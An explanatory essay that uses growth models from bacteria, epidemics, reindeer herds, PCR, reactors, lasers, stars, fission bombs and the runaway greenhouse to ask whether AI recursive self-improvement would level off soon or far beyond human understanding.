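# What stops runaway processes, and whether recursive self-improvement would level off

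## What it means for a process to run away, and to level off

A runaway process is one in which growth causes more growth. Examples include epidemics, nuclear chain reactions, and the squeal of a microphone left too close to a loudspeaker. None of them grows forever. An epidemic runs short of people to infect, a chain reaction blows its fuel apart, and the squeal gets as loud as the amplifier can make it.

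Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, would be a runaway process too if each round of improvement sped up the next. Hardly anyone who studies it thinks it could continue without limit, but people disagree about where it would stop. Some expect it to flatten soon, and others only at levels that no human could understand. Judging between these views requires a few ideas from the study of growth, most of which can be introduced using bacteria in a flask.

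### Positive feedback and doubling time

A thousand cells of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, are growing in warm broth. In good conditions each cell splits in two about every 20 minutes, so the more cells there are, the more new cells appear in the next 20 minutes. This is positive feedback, a loop in which more of a quantity makes that quantity grow faster.

People often confuse two measures of how fast the flask is growing. Absolute growth is the number of cells it gains per hour, and the growth rate is that gain as a share of the cells already there. In a young flask, absolute growth keeps rising while the growth rate stays constant. A constant growth rate means a constant doubling time, here 20 minutes. The thousand cells become 8,000 after one hour (three doublings) and about a trillion after ten hours (thirty doublings).

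In symbols:

dy/dt = ky

Here y is the quantity at time t, dy/dt is its absolute growth at that moment, and k is the growth rate. The solution is exponential growth, y(t) = y(0)e^(kt), where y(0) is the starting amount and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.693/k (0.693 being the natural logarithm of 2), so for the flask k is about 2.08 per hour. In hyperbolic growth, which is faster still, k rises with y.

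### The reproduction number

Growth in the same flask can also be described by the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of successors each unit produces. For a bacterium that always survives to split in two, R is 2. If half the cells die before they divide, R is 1 and the population stays the same size, no matter how fast the survivors divide.

The generation time, T, is the time one trip around the loop takes. After n generations the starting number has multiplied by R to the power n, which makes the threshold at one very sharp. Over a hundred generations, a population grows almost 14,000-fold if R is 1.1 and shrinks about 38,000-fold if R is 0.9. The growth rate, k, is the natural logarithm of R, divided by T. Since the logarithm of one is zero, k is positive only when R is above one, so a runaway starts when the reproduction number exceeds one and stops when it falls to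 one. The generation time affects how fast the process grows, but not whether it grows.

Epidemiologists count the people each case infects, and nuclear physicists count the further fissions each fission sets off. Some loops have no units to count, but R still has a counterpart in them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The volume climbs in steps, about one every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap. Here, the counterpart of R is the strength of the sound on one trip divided by its strength on the trip before. The squeal builds while this ratio is above one. Once the amplifier reaches its maximum power, the ratio falls to one and the volume holds steady.

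### The logistic equation

At its opening pace the flask would hold more than the mass of the Earth in about 41 hours. Something has to give, and in 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst wrote down the simplest way for it to do so:

dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L)

The new symbol L is the ceiling, and the bracket is the share of it still unused. When y is much smaller than L, the bracket is almost one and growth is nearly exponential. When y reaches L, the bracket is zero and growth stops. The bracket is a form of damping, which means any effect that weakens growth as the growing quantity or its by-products increase.

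The resulting curve is the logistic curve, the simplest of the S-curves (or sigmoids). Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trace the shape to a self-reinforcing process that weakens beyond a certain point. Suppose the flask can hold a trillion cells, roughly what a litre of rich broth supports:

| Hours | Cells, no ceiling | Cells, ceiling of 1 trillion | Doubling time at that moment, with the ceiling |
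|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.8 billion | 16.5 billion | 20 minutes |
| 9 | 134 billion | 118 billion | 23 minutes |
| 10 | 1.07 trillion | 518 billion | 41 minutes |
| 11 | 8.6 trillion | 896 billion | 3.2 hours |
| 12 | 69 trillion | 986 billion | 23 hours |

With the ceiling in place, the flask gains 400 billion cells between the ninth hour and the tenth, 378 billion in the next hour and only 90 billion in the hour after that. Absolute growth is fastest at the inflection point, which on a logistic curve is at exactly half the ceiling. This flask reaches it just before the tenth hour. The growth rate per cell has been falling since the first minute, imperceptibly at first, and has halved by the inflection point. Someone who reports that growth "is slowing" could mean either absolute growth or the growth rate per cell, but only the growth rate per cell is falling before the inflection point.

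The inflection point also comes well before growth stops. In steps of 20 minutes, the flask's reproduction number is 2/(1 + y/L), which is 2 when the flask is nearly empty, 1.33 at the inflection point, and 1 only at the ceiling.

Real damping need not follow Verhulst's straight line. Sandberg and colleagues treat the general case, in which the damping term can be almost any function that declines from one to zero as the quantity approaches its ceiling, L. The inflection point then need not be at half the ceiling. On the Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, it comes at about 37 per cent. Verhulst's equation also takes L as given. In the flask, L depends on food, space and the cells' tolerance of their own waste. Headroom is the ratio of the ceiling to the present level. In the flask, it starts at a billion and falls to two by the inflection point.

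### After growth ends

The equation for a logistic curve guarantees a plateau. Some real populations also level off. For example, if a technician steadily adds fresh broth to a flask of growing cells and removes old broth at the same rate, the population settles at a size where new cells just replace those that die or wash out.

As cells in a sealed flask eat their food, their reproduction number falls to one and the population stops growing. Nothing holds the number there, so it drops below one as the cells starve, and the population crashes.

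Growth can also resume by a different mechanism. In a broth of glucose and lactose, *E. coli* uses up the glucose first, and its population levels off. After a pause, during which the cells make the enzymes for digesting lactose, the population grows again towards a new ceiling. An S-curve fitted to the glucose phase could predict that phase's ceiling exactly and still underestimate the flask's final population.

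This possibility matters for AI, where "levelling off" might describe one method or the whole field. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, considers what would happen if present methods stopped short of good research judgement. Getting past that point would take a new idea, such as a successor to the transformer, the neural-network design behind all of today's leading models. The old curve could not show whether such an idea would turn up, or how soon.

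### Good's argument

The idea that machine intelligence might increase itself in this way goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

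Good's argument depends heavily on a step he left implicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* spells out that the design process has to repeat, with each machine building the next. Repetition alone does not produce an explosion, though. Suppose a single number could measure a machine's ability, which is itself a contentious idea. If the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, the fourth 2.5 per cent better than the third, and the gain keeps halving, then ability levels off about 21 per cent above where it started, however many machines follow. The ratio between one machine's ability and the next's corresponds to the reproduction number, and here it sinks towards one. If every machine is instead 10 per cent better than its predecessor, ability grows almost 14,000-fold in a hundred rounds. Good gave a reason to expect the loop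 to exist, but how long the ratio stays above one depends on how much harder each better machine is to design, which no argument from the definition of intelligence can settle.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the loop in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Some definitions are broader than others. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and writes that "We are not there yet". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. The broad sense is more useful for asking where the process would level off, since it does not assume an answer. An intelligence explosion, meaning very fast, accelerating growth in AI capability, is then one possible result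 of RSI.

In the broad sense, RSI has begun. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's researchers attribute much of this to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97 per cent of the performance that weak supervision loses, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in about a week. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

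People still contribute most by choosing what to try and noticing when it has failed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test from the summer of 2026 in which agents had to answer the research questions of unpublished papers without seeing the papers. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at the rest, and they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly stopped working.

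### Two claims about the ceiling

One view is that self-improvement will level off, probably soon, because all exponentials do. Steep curves in nature keep turning out to be the lower half of an S-curve, and on this view the steep curves of AI progress will too. Anthropic describes a scenario like this, in which its trends prove to be S-curves already close to the bend. It thinks the scenario is unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve, which has not yet bent.

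On the rival view, growth must end, but self-improvement will level off only at levels humans could not comprehend. Good leaned toward this view, writing that later machines would be designed by ultraintelligent machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discussions of RSI sometimes assume that an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then model the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. The paper suggests the process could level off well below that, for example at the limits of silicon chips or of the available training data.

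Both views start from the fact that growth ends, but each needs a further assumption. Growth will level off soon only if there is little headroom, meaning that the ceiling is close to the present level. For growth to level off beyond human comprehension, there must be a lot of headroom, plus some reason to think that AI at the ceiling would be opaque to people and not merely better than they are. Many outcomes lie between these two. For example, AI could go well past the best human researchers and then stall at a level that humans can still study and follow.

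The two claims can both be true if "soon" refers to a date, and they conflict only if it means after little further improvement. Raising the flask's ceiling a thousandfold delays the inflection point by only ten doublings, or three hours and twenty minutes. A fast enough process could level off within a few years and still end far above where it started.

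## Running out of what the process feeds on

The simplest way for a runaway process to stop is to deplete something it needs. Growth sometimes continues past the point where the supply can sustain it, and what happens afterwards depends largely on whether the supply renews itself.

### Epidemics and herd immunity

The standard model of an epidemic goes back to a 1927 paper by William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick. It sorts people into susceptible, infected and recovered, which is why epidemiologists call it the SIR model, and it assumes that recovery brings immunity. If S is the susceptible share of the population and I the infected share, then:

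dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

Here β is the number of people one case would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. If β is 0.4 and γ is 0.2, an infection lasts five days on average, and each early case infects an average of two others. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people each case infects before any immunity has built up.

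As the disease spreads, more of each infected person's contacts are already immune, and the reproduction number falls to R0 × S, where S is the share of the population still susceptible. It reaches one when S is 1/R0. By then, the share of the population that has caught the disease is 1 − 1/R0, the herd immunity threshold. With an R0 of 2, the threshold is one half.

The number of people infected at any one time stops growing at the threshold, but new infections continue. Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, work out how many. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating shows that S + I − (ln S)/R0 keeps the same value throughout the epidemic. That value is 1, because at the start S is almost 1 and I almost 0. Setting S to 0.5 and R0 to 2 gives an I of 0.153, so about 15 per cent of the population is infected at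 the moment the threshold arrives. These people infect others, who infect somewhat fewer, and the chains take time to die out. Once I has fallen to zero, the total share who have caught the disease, z, satisfies:

z = 1 − e^(−R0·z)

The formula has an intuitive explanation. If each infected person makes R0 potentially infectious contacts at random, the average person receives R0·z of them over the whole epidemic, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−R0·z). For an R0 of 2, z is 0.797, so about 80 per cent of people catch the disease, an overshoot of 30 percentage points beyond the 50 per cent at which growth in infections ended.

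| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Share who eventually catch the disease | Overshoot (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 37% | 17 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 27 |
| 5 | 80% | 99% | 19 |

Nguyen and colleagues prove that overshoot in this model cannot exceed 29.8 per cent of the population, which it reaches when R0 is about 2.15. A much more contagious disease infects nearly everyone before the peak and leaves few people to catch it afterwards.

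They also compare the model with the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, a Brazilian city that did little to control it. R0 there was about 2.3, for which the model predicts an overshoot of about 29 per cent. Antibody surveys suggest that 36 per cent of residents had caught the virus when infections peaked in late April 2020, and that a further 30 per cent caught it by mid-August. That 30 per cent matches the predicted overshoot well, but the model predicts that infections would keep growing until 57 per cent of residents had caught the virus. Either the survey figures are too low or something besides depletion was slowing the spread.

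Changes in behaviour are one candidate, and they can also affect overshoot. *The Complex Interplay Between Risk Tolerance and the Spread of Infectious Diseases* (2024) considers an extreme case in which people protect themselves perfectly and far faster than the disease spreads. The epidemic then ends at the herd immunity threshold, with no overshoot.

In an epidemic, the number of people who have ever caught the disease follows an S-curve and levels off at a ceiling, while the number currently infected rises and then falls to zero. Predicting the ceiling requires knowing how many people were susceptible at the start, and *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) shows that this number is hard to estimate from early case counts.

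### Bacteria in a closed flask

In the SIR model, the reproduction number falls steadily from the first case. Bacteria can run out of food much more suddenly. A cell divides at nearly full speed as long as it can find enough to eat, even when the broth is mostly used up, and each generation eats about as much as all the earlier generations put together. If the cells double every 20 minutes, 97 per cent of the food is left 100 minutes before it runs out, and half is left 20 minutes before.

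Lim, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing systematic changes in the transcriptome during the transition from exponential growth*, grew *E. coli* in three broths, one short of carbon, one of nitrogen and one of sulfur. In all three, the cells grew exponentially for six hours, doubling every 95 to 120 minutes, and had stopped growing by eight hours. The slowdown took little more than one doubling time, whereas a logistic curve with the same initial growth rate takes more than six to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

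In each broth, the scarcest element limited growth, however much of the others remained. The cells responded to the shortage by cutting back the machinery for making proteins, switching on genes that protect against stress, and entering the stationary phase, in which the population stays roughly level for a time. In the broth short of carbon, they also took back acetate they had earlier released as waste.

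Lim and colleagues knew which shortage stopped growth because they chose it. The cause is less certain in ordinary rich broth. The usual account is that nutrients run out there too, and *The Culture Environment Influences Both Gene Regulation and Phenotypic Heterogeneity* reports that the sugar available per bacterium fell about tenfold between the third and sixth hours, just as growth was ending. But in *Reconsidering Dogmas about the Growth of Bacterial Populations*, Ughy, Nagyapati and colleagues (2023) removed the cells from broth in which *E. coli* had stopped growing, added a few back, and found that the population grew to the same density again. Richer broths did not raise that density either. The group concluded that the cells had stopped because they switched into a different, non-dividing state, not because of hunger or accumulated poison. This is a minority view, but it suggests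 that a population can stop growing with food left over. It does not conflict with the experiments on deliberate shortages.

### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea, as an emergency food supply for the crew of a radio station. The crew soon left, and the reindeer had no predators. The biologist David Klein visited three times over the following decades. His counts, in Klein (1968), *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island*, have made the herd a standard example of boom and bust:

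| Year | Reindeer |
|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 |
| 1957 | 1,350 |
| 1963 | 6,000 |
| 1966 | 42 |

The 1957 figure is an estimate based on the 1,226 animals Klein counted and an allowance for those he missed. The herd grew by about 34 per cent a year up to 1957 and 28 per cent a year from then until 1963.

The reindeer ate lichens in winter. On a neighbouring island without reindeer, the lichen mat was 8 to 12 centimetres deep, but by 1963 the mat on St Matthew's old winter pastures was seldom deeper than 1 centimetre. Adult reindeer weighed about 40 per cent less than in 1957. The winter of 1963–64 was one of the snowiest on record in the region, and almost the whole herd starved. The bones Klein examined in 1966 had no fat in the marrow. He could identify only one of the 42 survivors as male. There were no calves, and the herd eventually died out.

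Klein blamed the food supply, acting "through interaction with climatic factors". Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005), in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, accept the counts but think the weather alone was enough to cause the crash. They argue that if food had been running out, the herd should have produced fewer calves and declined over several years. Klein had reported a drop from 75 calves per hundred cows in 1957 to 60 in 1963, but Miller and colleagues trace the higher figure to an unrepresentative sample and put the ratio at about 60 in both years. They also point to Bathurst Island, in Arctic Canada, where 83 per cent of the caribou died in one bad winter although there were only about three animals per 100 square kilometres.

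The main evidence against weather as the sole cause of the crash is that other herds in the region lived through the same winter. Klein noted that reindeer on St Paul Island survived it well, and that those on Nunivak Island suffered losses but no collapse. But nobody recorded the snow on St Matthew, so conditions there may have been worse. Klein later reconstructed the winter with two climatologists. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*, they concluded that deep, crusted snow had cut the animals off from food that was "already depleted". The storms almost certainly determined when the herd crashed, and overgrazing probably made the losses worse. It is still unknown whether a herd with plenty of lichen would have survived. Even Miller and colleagues think that the food supply would eventually have limited the herd.

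### Stocks and flows

The reindeer on St Matthew ate lichens as well as sedges and grasses. The sedges and grasses, which they grazed in summer, grew back every year, and Klein found no lasting damage to them even in 1963. These plants were a flow, a supply that keeps arriving. The lichens were closer to a stock, a supply built up in the past that use draws down, because they grow back very slowly. Klein and Shulski (2011), in *The Role of Lichens, Reindeer, and Climate in Ecosystem Change*, cite a botanist who visited the nearby Pribilof Islands in 1892 and judged that lichens there needed at least 20 years to develop fully, even in ideal conditions. Two decades after the crash, St Matthew had regained only about a tenth of its lichen.

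A flow of food can hold a population steady. If an island grows enough winter food each year for 2,000 reindeer, a larger herd runs short of food and a smaller one has room to grow, so numbers tend to settle near 2,000. A stock of food lets the herd grow past that level for a while, but the larger the herd gets, the faster the stock disappears. Klein cites an early estimate that put the safe limit for reindeer pasture at 16 to 18 animals per square mile, or roughly 2,000 to 2,300 for the whole of St Matthew. Growing at 28 per cent a year, the herd would have passed that level in about 1959. It could keep growing for another four years because it was eating lichen that had accumulated over decades. Overgrazing also reduced how much lichen could grow back, so the number of reindeer the island could support was falling while the herd was still growing.

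Reindeer introduced elsewhere have had different fates. Klein and Shulski describe two herds that began on the Pribilofs in 1911. The St Paul herd grew from 25 animals to more than 2,000 by 1938, but only two were left by 1951. The St George herd grew from 15 to 222 in 11 years, shrank, and then stayed at 40 to 60 for the next 15 years. Hunters could reach the St George herd more easily, which probably helped to keep it small. On South Georgia, a South Atlantic island with milder winters than St Matthew, the reindeer appeared to have settled at about 4,000 when Klein wrote. A renewable food supply therefore produces a plateau only if the population stops growing before it damages the supply. Hunting, predators or an early food shortage can each stop the growth.

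A supply can be a stock over a short period and a flow over a longer one. During a single fast epidemic, susceptible people are a stock, because hardly any new ones appear. Over decades, births add more. Before vaccination, births added enough to keep measles circulating in large cities, with an average reproduction number close to one.

Recursive self-improvement also draws on both stocks and flows. Factories keep producing new chips, while the text that people have already written is closer to a stock. However, training on text does not use it up, and a trained model keeps its abilities when new text runs out. Running short of an input would therefore be more likely to stall AI progress than to reverse it, unless existing systems needed that input to keep running, as they need electricity.

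### The plateau in the polymerase chain reaction

It can be hard to tell which ingredient has run out, even when the full list is known. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard laboratory method for copying DNA, starts with only the DNA, nucleotides (its building blocks), an enzyme called polymerase, and primers, short strands from which each new copy grows. Heating separates the two strands of the DNA. Cooling lets primers attach to them, and the polymerase then extends each primer into a full strand. Each cycle can double the amount of DNA, so 30 cycles could turn one molecule into about a billion. In later cycles the gains shrink and the amount levels off.

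In *The PCR plateau phase*, Kainz (2000) concluded that PCR levels off mainly because the copied double-stranded DNA binds to the polymerase, leaving less of it to make new copies, rather than because an ingredient runs out. When Kainz added ready-made DNA fragments to new reactions, thirty fragments per molecule of polymerase stopped the copying completely, and this was about as much DNA as a normal reaction contains at its plateau. Adding polymerase to reactions that had slowed or stopped improved them significantly.

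Jansson and Hedman (2019), in *Challenging the proposed causes of the PCR plateau phase*, reached the opposite conclusion by adding two kinds of DNA. Unrelated fragments blocked the polymerase, as Kainz had found. But copies of the DNA that the reaction was meant to amplify, which are what accumulate in the tube, did much less harm because the reaction could use them as templates. Adding primers increased both the speed of copying and the final yield. Jansson and Hedman concluded that the main cause of the plateau was that the primers ran out, although the result depends on how the reaction is designed.

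Other evidence also suggests that the primers limit the reaction. *Simulation of between Repeat Variability in Real Time PCR Reactions* found that the main slowdown began when the number of copies was close to the number of primers supplied, and that changing the primer concentration moved this point. A calculation by Ruijter and van den Hoff (2025), in *Analysis of qPCR Data*, suggests that efficiency starts to fall much earlier, when copies number only 1 per cent of the primers. In a standard mix, nucleotides would not become limiting until about ten cycles after that. The primers would be gone by then, so most of the nucleotides would never be used.

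PCR probably does plateau because it runs out of ingredients after all, at least in the case of primers, but researchers still don't fully agree. *Inhibition of the PCR by genomic DNA*, from 2023, attributes the plateau to a combination of used-up ingredients and inhibition by the product. A shortage of primers and a build-up of product can both slow the reaction gradually, so the shape of the curve does not distinguish between them. The most informative experiments added more of one ingredient and checked whether the plateau rose. That test can still mislead if the added material behaves differently from what is already in the tube, as Kainz's fragments seem to have done.

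## Brakes that the growth itself sets off

A process can also stop with plenty of fuel left because its own growth produces something that slows it. The copied DNA in PCR would be such a brake if Kainz was right that it ties up the polymerase. How far a process grows before it stops depends on how strong the brake is and how soon it responds.

### The pulse in a research reactor

A TRIGA is a research reactor in which operators can safely set off a runaway chain reaction. They hold the power at about 100 watts, then use compressed air to fire a control rod out of the core. The power rises to hundreds of megawatts and collapses within about a second, without anyone touching the controls. Ravnik (2026), in *Reactor Physics of Pulsing*, traces the collapse to the fuel, a mixture of uranium and hydrogen. The hydrogen slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium. As the fuel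 heats up, the hydrogen slows them less effectively and the uranium absorbs more of them without splitting, so fewer cause another fission.

Reactivity is roughly the amount by which a reactor's reproduction number exceeds one. About 0.7 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, on average about ten seconds after the fission. If the reactivity is below 0.007, the chain reaction cannot sustain itself without these late neutrons, so it grows fairly slowly. Above 0.007 it can grow without them, and the power can double in milliseconds.

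The Nordheim-Fuchs model, named after the physicists Lothar Nordheim and Klaus Fuchs, describes a pulse above that threshold. It ignores the late neutrons and assumes that no heat escapes from the fuel during the pulse:

dP/dt = (x − αT)P/Λ

dT/dt = P/C

Here P is the power and T is how much the fuel has warmed since the start. The excess, x, is the reactivity above 0.007 once the rod is out, and α is the reactivity lost per degree of warming. Λ is the neutrons' generation time, and C is the heat needed to warm the fuel by one degree. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating, from a starting power small enough to ignore, gives:

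P = (C/Λ)(xT − αT²/2)

The power peaks when T reaches x/α, the point at which the warming has cancelled the whole excess. It returns to zero when T reaches 2x/α, so the fuel warms by twice the amount needed to stop the power growing.

*Evaluation of the Fuchs-Nordheim model including heat capacity variation* (Barros, Cabral and colleagues, 2026) works through an example of a reactor power pulse. Reactivity starts 0.014 above the prompt-critical threshold and falls by 0.0001 for each degree Celsius the fuel warms, and a neutron generation lasts a tenth of a millisecond. At first, the power doubles every 5 milliseconds. It peaks at 297 megawatts, when the fuel has warmed by 140 °C, and the fuel warms by about 280 °C in total. If the power started at 100 watts, it would grow about 3 million-fold by the peak, which is between 21 and 22 doublings.

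The fuel overshoots for the same reason that an epidemic does. At the peak the chain reaction has stopped growing, but it is also releasing heat faster than at any other time, and it goes on heating the fuel while it dies away. In this model the decline releases exactly as much heat as the rise. Substituting the formula for P into the second equation shows why:

dT/dt = (x/Λ)T(1 − T/L), where L = 2x/α

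This is Verhulst's equation. The fuel's temperature follows a logistic curve, and the peak in power is the curve's inflection point.

The ceiling, L, depends on only two numbers, so it is easier to predict than the peak power. When Barros and colleagues let the fuel's heat capacity rise with temperature, the peak power rose by 10 per cent, to 327 megawatts. Another group calculated about 1,200 megawatts for the same initial reactivity. Barros and colleagues attribute the gap to different reactor constants.

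Doubling the excess x doubles the final warming and quadruples the peak power. *Maximum Reactivity Insertion*, a safety analysis on the website of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calculates how large a pulse the fuel can survive. It assumes that the hottest spot warms 3.69 times as much as the average and must stay below 1,100 °C. In the worst case, with a core already at 200 °C, the largest safe reactivity is 1.9 times the threshold for a fast pulse. Above that, the brake would still end the pulse, but the fuel might already be damaged.

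The brake also wears off as the fuel cools. The fuel regains the reactivity it lost, and the chain reaction can start again. Operators prevent this by dropping the control rods back into the core about five seconds after the pulse.

### Lasers

The reactor's brake depends on all the heat released so far, so it keeps tightening as long as the reactor produces any power. A laser's brake depends mostly on its current power, so the power levels off.

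A laser contains a material whose atoms a pump, such as a bright lamp, keeps in an excited state. Light passing through makes the atoms release more light of the same wavelength, and mirrors send it back for another pass. If the gain on each pass is greater than the loss, the light grows exponentially. But each excited atom can release its energy only once before the pump has to excite it again, so brighter light leaves fewer excited atoms and lowers the gain. LibreTexts' *Built-up of Laser Oscillation and Continuous Wave Operation*, part of a free online textbook, gives the gain as:

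g = g₀/(1 + P/Pₛ)

Here g₀ is the gain in dim light, P is the power of the light, and Pₛ is the power at which the gain has halved. The power stops growing when the gain has fallen to equal the loss, l, at P = Pₛ(g₀/l − 1). If g₀ is three times the loss, the laser settles at twice Pₛ. Doubling g₀ by pumping harder would raise this to five times Pₛ.

The light starts from random quantum noise, so it grows a great deal before the brake has much effect. For a small neodymium laser with a beam a fifth of a millimetre wide and mirrors a metre or two apart, the formula in LibreTexts implies growth of very roughly 10 billion-fold.

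Even a laser with a stable plateau can overshoot it. When the pump is switched on suddenly, many lasers emit a few sharp spikes, followed by shrinking oscillations around the final power, as RP Photonics' *Relaxation Oscillations* describes. According to LibreTexts' *Stability and Relaxation Oscillations*, this happens because the gain responds too slowly to changes in the light. By the time a spike has used up the excited atoms, the remaining gain can't sustain that much light. The power collapses, the pump re-excites the atoms, and the light builds up again. With hard enough pumping, the gain responds faster and the oscillations disappear.

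### The helium flash

The Sun's core regulates its own temperature. If its nuclear reactions sped up, the extra heat would raise the pressure and make the core expand. The expansion would cool the core and slow the reactions again. In effect the core has a negative heat capacity, since adding heat leaves it cooler.

The thermostat depends on hot gas having a higher pressure than cold gas. Late in the life of a star like the Sun, helium left over from burning hydrogen collects in the core and becomes degenerate, which means it is so dense that its pressure comes from a quantum effect that keeps electrons apart. Temperature hardly affects this pressure. *Helium burning in moderate-mass stars* (Weiss, 2011) shows that a small rise in temperature dies away in ordinary gas but grows exponentially in a degenerate core.

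Helium ignites at about 100 million degrees. Near that temperature the reaction rate rises as roughly the fortieth power of temperature, according to Serenelli and Fukugita, in *Burst Neutrinos from Nitrogen Flash*, so a core 1 per cent hotter burns helium almost 50 per cent faster. Weiss's model of a star with the mass of the Sun shows how the runaway develops:

| Time since the previous row | Power from burning helium, relative to the Sun's total output |
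|---|---|
| – | 0.00000001 |
| 18 million years | 0.001 |
| 3.3 million years | 1,000 |
| 180 years | 10 billion |

At the peak, the power multiplies by e (about 2.7) within hours, according to *Hydrodynamic simulations of the core helium flash* (2009).

The heat ends the runaway. Once the core is hot enough, ordinary gas pressure matters again, the core expands, and the thermostat starts working. Smaller flashes follow, closer and closer to the centre, until the whole core has stopped being degenerate and helium burns steadily. Only a few per cent of the helium has burned by then. Nobody has seen a helium flash, because the energy expands the core rather than reaching the surface as a burst of light, and the star gets slightly dimmer. The account therefore rests on models, although Serenelli and Fukugita note that simulations in two and three dimensions broadly agree with the simpler ones.

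A heavier star burns the same fuel without a flash. In Weiss's model of a star three times as massive as the Sun, the core is not degenerate when helium ignites. The power from helium takes 2 million years to rise from a hundredth of the Sun's output to four times the Sun's output, then levels off near its rate for the rest of the helium-burning phase.

### Fission bombs

A bomb's chain reaction also heats its fuel, but it stops growing because the core flies apart. As the uranium expands, the gaps between nuclei widen and more neutrons escape without hitting anything. Reed (2017), in *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*, explains that a chain reaction can continue only while the core's radius multiplied by its density stays above a certain value. Density falls as the cube of the radius, so the product falls as the square. A core with twice the minimum mass for a chain reaction has to expand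 by only about a centimetre before the reaction stops growing.

Each generation of neutrons takes about ten billionths of a second, far too short a time for the metal to move a centimetre. The fissions also release too little energy to expand the core much until very late. Reed adapts a calculation from the physicist Robert Serber's 1943 lectures at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Suppose the number of fissions doubles each generation in a 60-kilogram core, the size of the one in the Hiroshima bomb. After 66 generations, the core would have released less energy than a ton of TNT. The Hiroshima explosion released as much energy as about 15,000 tons, nearly all of it in the last few generations.

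The Hiroshima bomb split about 2 per cent of its uranium, a little over a kilogram, or about 3 × 10²⁴ nuclei. A chain reaction that starts with a single fission reaches that number after roughly 81 doublings. The brake stopped the reaction fewer than six doublings before it would have used up the core, but that was early enough to leave about 98 per cent of the uranium unsplit.

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, describes the bomb's efficiency as a race between the neutrons and the expansion of the core. The expansion was the brake, and the designers put much of their work into delaying it. They surrounded the core with a heavy metal shell, the tamper, which reflected neutrons back in and slowed the expansion with its weight. They also had to prevent the chain reaction from starting while the pieces of the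 core were still coming together. If it had started then, the reproduction number would have been only slightly above one, and the heat could have pushed the core apart after a much smaller explosion. The size of the explosion could therefore vary widely even with the same fuel and the same kind of brake.

### The runaway greenhouse

As a planet's surface warms, it radiates more heat to space, which normally acts as a brake on further warming. Water weakens this brake because warmth evaporates more of it, and the vapour traps heat. On Earth today, the brake is still strong enough that each round of extra vapour and warming is smaller than the last.

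A runaway greenhouse begins when the brake stops working altogether. Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain in *The Runaway Greenhouse* that a very moist atmosphere lets almost no heat from the surface escape directly. The heat that reaches space comes from a layer high up, where the air is thin enough to let it out. Once water vapour makes up most of the atmosphere, further warming adds vapour at the bottom but leaves that layer at the same temperature, so the planet radiates the same amount of heat however hot the surface becomes.

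For a planet of Earth's mass, this limit is 280 to 310 watts per square metre in the calculations that *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) reviews. Earth absorbs about 239 watts per square metre of sunlight, so it can still radiate away as much heat as it absorbs. Goldblatt and Watson expect the brightening Sun to push Earth past the limit in about 2 billion years. They think adding carbon dioxide almost certainly could not, though they do not rule out a jump to a much warmer climate short of a full runaway.

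On a planet past the limit, the oceans evaporate. If all of Earth's oceans evaporated, the atmosphere would hold about 100,000 times as much water vapour as now, and the vapour would press on the surface with 273 times today's air pressure. The warming would continue after the liquid water was gone, because the planet would still absorb more heat than it emitted. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that the warming ends at about 1,400 kelvin (1,100 °C), when the surface is hot enough to glow in the near-infrared, at wavelengths that water vapour lets through. Boukrouche, Lichtenberg and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Beyond runaway*, identify a second way for the heat to escape. Once the surface is dry, hot air mixes upward into the thin upper atmosphere, which can then radiate more strongly.

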